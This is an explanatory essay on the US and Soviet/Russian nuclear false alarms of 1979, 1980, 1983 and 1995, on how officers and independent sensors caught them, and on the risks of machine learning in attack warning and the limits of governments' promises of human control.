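Adding people does not necessarily help either. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed somebody else was checking. People made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the result, but not when they were just following a procedure. A warning centre that wants a second opinion should ask a named officer for one before she sees the machine's result or hears her colleague's opinion.

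## What do past false alarms of missile attack show?

Officers in warning centres have had to decide whether to trust a machine's warning of nuclear attack. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in the United States are the best documented. Accounts of those in the Soviet Union in 1983 and Russia in 1995 rely more on interviews and later reconstruction.

The American alarms passed through NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a back-up centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

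Most false indications in the US warning system went no further than the duty officers. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the satellites can mistake other heat sources for a rocket. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless detections and sensor adjustments, or about seven a day. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none led to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

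### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at NORAD and the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) says in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

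*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation of the alarm, mostly in a memo by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but within a minute officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. By then fighters were taking off, and so was the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although he was not on board.

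Brown was assessing his own department, and other accounts are less reassuring. He wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The headline is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo or with NORAD's briefing to Senator Hart, in which officers said they had thought almost from the start that a false alarm was very probable.

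Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers when the simulated attack somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money. After the alarm it got a $16 million test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by GAO, Congress's auditors.

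### A faulty chip, June 1980

Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Seven months later a different part failed. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD said it had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

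Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated adds that some sensors had direct lines to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, so officers there did not have to rely on NORAD's reports.

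The cause was apparently a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. NORAD checked that the lines worked by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see that its messages were reporting an attack.

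Engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June this produced a second false warning of attack, which again sent bomber crews to their aircraft. In July Brown told a surprised Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in further tests. NORAD then replaced the line-check message with an ordinary test message and added software to compare each outgoing warning with the data it was based on.

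The procedures for dealing with the alarm also caused some trouble. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling such a conference automatically starts preparing certain aircraft for take-off, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours.

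One of these alarms almost reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. According to Robert Gates's memoir, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. I think June is more likely because the time of the calls matches that alarm and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250.

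### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite on watch, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. They infer that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The designers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to reduce background light.

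Petrov decided that the alarm was false. His reasons are partly a reconstruction:

- He expected an American attack to be massive, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles.
- The satellites had joined the warning system only that year, and Chatham House says that he knew from experience how patchy Soviet early warning was. It also describes his decision as a gut feeling.
- No radar had confirmed the launches.

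The first reason is a good one if he was right about American plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show that few. Seeing five would then divide the odds of an attack by 50. But this reasoning would not have helped the American centre in 1979, where the false alarm showed an enormous attack. It could also have led him to dismiss a small real attack aimed at the Soviet leadership.

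The third reason was weaker than it sounds. Soviet radars could detect missiles only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, about 15 minutes after the satellites should have detected them. Petrov made up his mind within minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was coming.

Accounts conflict over what Petrov did next. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while Chatham House says he reported the launches to his superiors as a false alarm. The alarm may also have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov later recalled getting calls for more information.

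The accounts conflict even more over what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. However, Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and at least three more levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision on how to respond. If all of them had believed the alarm, the likely result was a preliminary command preparing the forces to receive a launch order. The leadership would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving that order. Petrov made the right decision without knowing how much depended on it, though he was probably not the last safeguard.

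### A real rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected the rocket, and its crew thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crew.

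The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian satellites reportedly showed no launches from American missile fields, which was evidence against a mass attack but left the rocket unexplained. After tracking it for several minutes, officers saw that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen.

The radar had worked properly, so a more accurate one would not have prevented this alarm. NORAD had similar cases. According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a radar on the American west coast reported with high confidence in October 1979 that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Five months later, NORAD tracked real Soviet missiles on a training launch and calculated that one might reach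 Alaska, Canada or Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, says the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

| Alarm | What failed | What the machine reported | What other sensors showed | Time to a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test software reached the live display | All-out attack | No launches | Doubts within 1 minute, decision in under 6 |
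| June 1980 | A chip altered outgoing messages | Changing numbers of missiles | No launches | Minutes |
| September 1983 | Satellite probably mistook sunlight for rocket plumes | Five missiles | Radars could not yet have seen them | Minutes |
| January 1995 | Norway's notice did not reach the radar crew | One rocket, correctly detected | Reportedly no launches from American missile fields | Minutes |

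### Doubt, sensors or luck?

Credit for catching these false alarms belongs to independent sensors and to the officers who checked them. The officers at the command posts had good grounds for doubt because they could check sensors that didn't share the fault. Brzezinski, who had only a telephone, was ready to retaliate until somebody told him what those sensors showed. But American officials interviewed or briefed afterwards tended to credit human judgement. Brown wrote of "human safeguards", and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part.

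That protection was partial. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four command posts, but every other sensor reported only to NORAD. If NORAD's computers had wrongly *removed* missiles that only those other sensors had detected, Strategic Air Command would have seen an empty screen and had no direct data to contradict it.

Petrov's case is better evidence for the value of human doubt, since he had no second sensor to consult in time. By the following year, the Soviet Union had apparently placed a satellite in a different orbit so that sunlight could not cause false readings in both views of the American missile fields at once, rather than relying on finding more officers like him.

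Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, thinks that luck mattered too. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of them, or if relations had been worse, officers might have sent up the bombers. Hart and Goldwater reported 147 possibly threatening detections in 18 months, so the chance that one would begin during a given ten-minute alarm was roughly 1 in 540. The officers didn't need much luck to avoid such a coincidence in peacetime. But peacetime figures are a poor guide to the risk in a crisis, when both sides would be moving forces and perhaps testing missiles, and officers would be readier to believe an alarm.

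A false alarm also risks provoking the other side. Starting bomber engines is sensible if an attack may be coming, but to Soviet intelligence it could have looked like preparation for one. When reporters asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the worry was reasonable and was disturbed by his own government's complacency.

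Official reviews also differed on how close the danger had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, because launching bombers by mistake would be a premature reaction but not a war.

### Alarms that ended badly are missing

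If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The past alarms that people can study will therefore all have ended safely, whether the safeguards were excellent or barely adequate.

How far each alarm was escalated is more informative than how it ended. If false alarms often reached the president and he usually dismissed them, the records should contain several such cases. None of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference, the next stage. That is reassuring, but four cases are so few that, at 95% confidence, as many as 53% of such conferences could lead to one.

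The records are incomplete as well. NORAD staff thought equipment faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept count before June 1980. Another false alert, on 28 May 1980, did not become public until 2012. The Soviet side has released much less, so the American cases may be better known without being more typical.

### Machine learning in attack warning

Supporters of machine learning in early warning hope that it will give leaders earlier notice and more time to think. It could save time by interpreting sensor data faster, but it can do little to make detection itself earlier, because a satellite can't see a rocket before its launch. In 1979 officers needed nearly six minutes to reject the alarm, about a fifth of the flight time of a land-based missile. A program that compared NORAD's display with the sensor data could have found the mismatch in seconds.

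That comparison needs only a simple rule, though, and NORAD added one for its outgoing messages after June 1980. Machine learning is more useful for ambiguous heat sources, because a program could learn from thousands of harmless detections and leave officers with fewer to discuss. It might also recognise when the sun, the clouds and a satellite were aligned in a way that could cause a false alarm.

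More ambitious systems would predict an attack before any launch, from signs such as troop movements, submarine departures or intercepted messages. This could add hours or days of warning instead of minutes. But the data are worst for this kind of prediction, because there is no past attack to learn from. Missile tests provide real examples of launches, but they don't show what a government does before it starts a nuclear war. Developers would have to use simulations, exercises and wars of other kinds, and the program might learn to recognise exercises rather than preparations for a real attack.

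An alignment that the designers had not foreseen apparently caused the 1983 alarm, so they would probably not have included it in any training data. A learned classifier might have reported an attack with as much confidence as the Soviet program did. Engineers could add the case afterwards, as they did with the satellites, but that would protect only against alarms of the same kind.

A hostile government could also try to deceive the system and, unlike earthquakes and clouds, it can adapt to the detector. It might imitate the signals that the program treats as harmless, or tamper with the data the program learns from. It could also cause false alarms until officers stopped believing real ones. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked in 1980 whether the officers who had recognised stray data so well could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

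Another danger is that software would merge all the sensor readings into a single probability of attack. Officers rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could see that one source disagreed with the others. A combined figure of 80% could hide that disagreement, and automation bias would make officers less likely to look for it. If a warning centre uses machine learning, it should keep the separate readings on the screen and give officers a direct line to the people who operate the sensors.

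Extra minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning, and leaders could instead use them to launch sooner. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, drew a different lesson from the June alarms. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he argued for forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

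### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so, but Russia was not a party to the statement.

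In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a broad resolution on military AI, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control by 115 votes to eight, with the United States and Russia both opposed. Such resolutions do not bind states.

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Under it, a president who ordered a launch after seeing only a program's report of an attack would still be in control of the decision. The American promise of 2022 is broader because it also covers informing the president, but it leaves unclear whether the human involved must examine the sensor data or may simply pass on the machine's conclusion.

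The Lima wording also doesn't cover steps short of a launch that could frighten the other side, such as starting bomber engines, sending up command aircraft or issuing a preliminary command of the kind that might have followed Petrov's alarm. In June 1980 a person ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft, but his instructions were to do so on *any* indication of attack. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors first, under most conditions. A promise of human control would allow either instruction, since a person gives the order in both cases.

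It also doesn't specify which human, or how many. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to be used if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. The officers would still have made the final decision, but automatic systems would have supplied nearly all their information.

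None of the promises sets a minimum time for the decision or a standard the machine must have met in tests. They also provide no way to check that states are complying. A state can let its rivals read the data from a seismic station, but it will not show them the software and procedures that lead to a nuclear launch, so other governments have to trust that it is keeping its promise.
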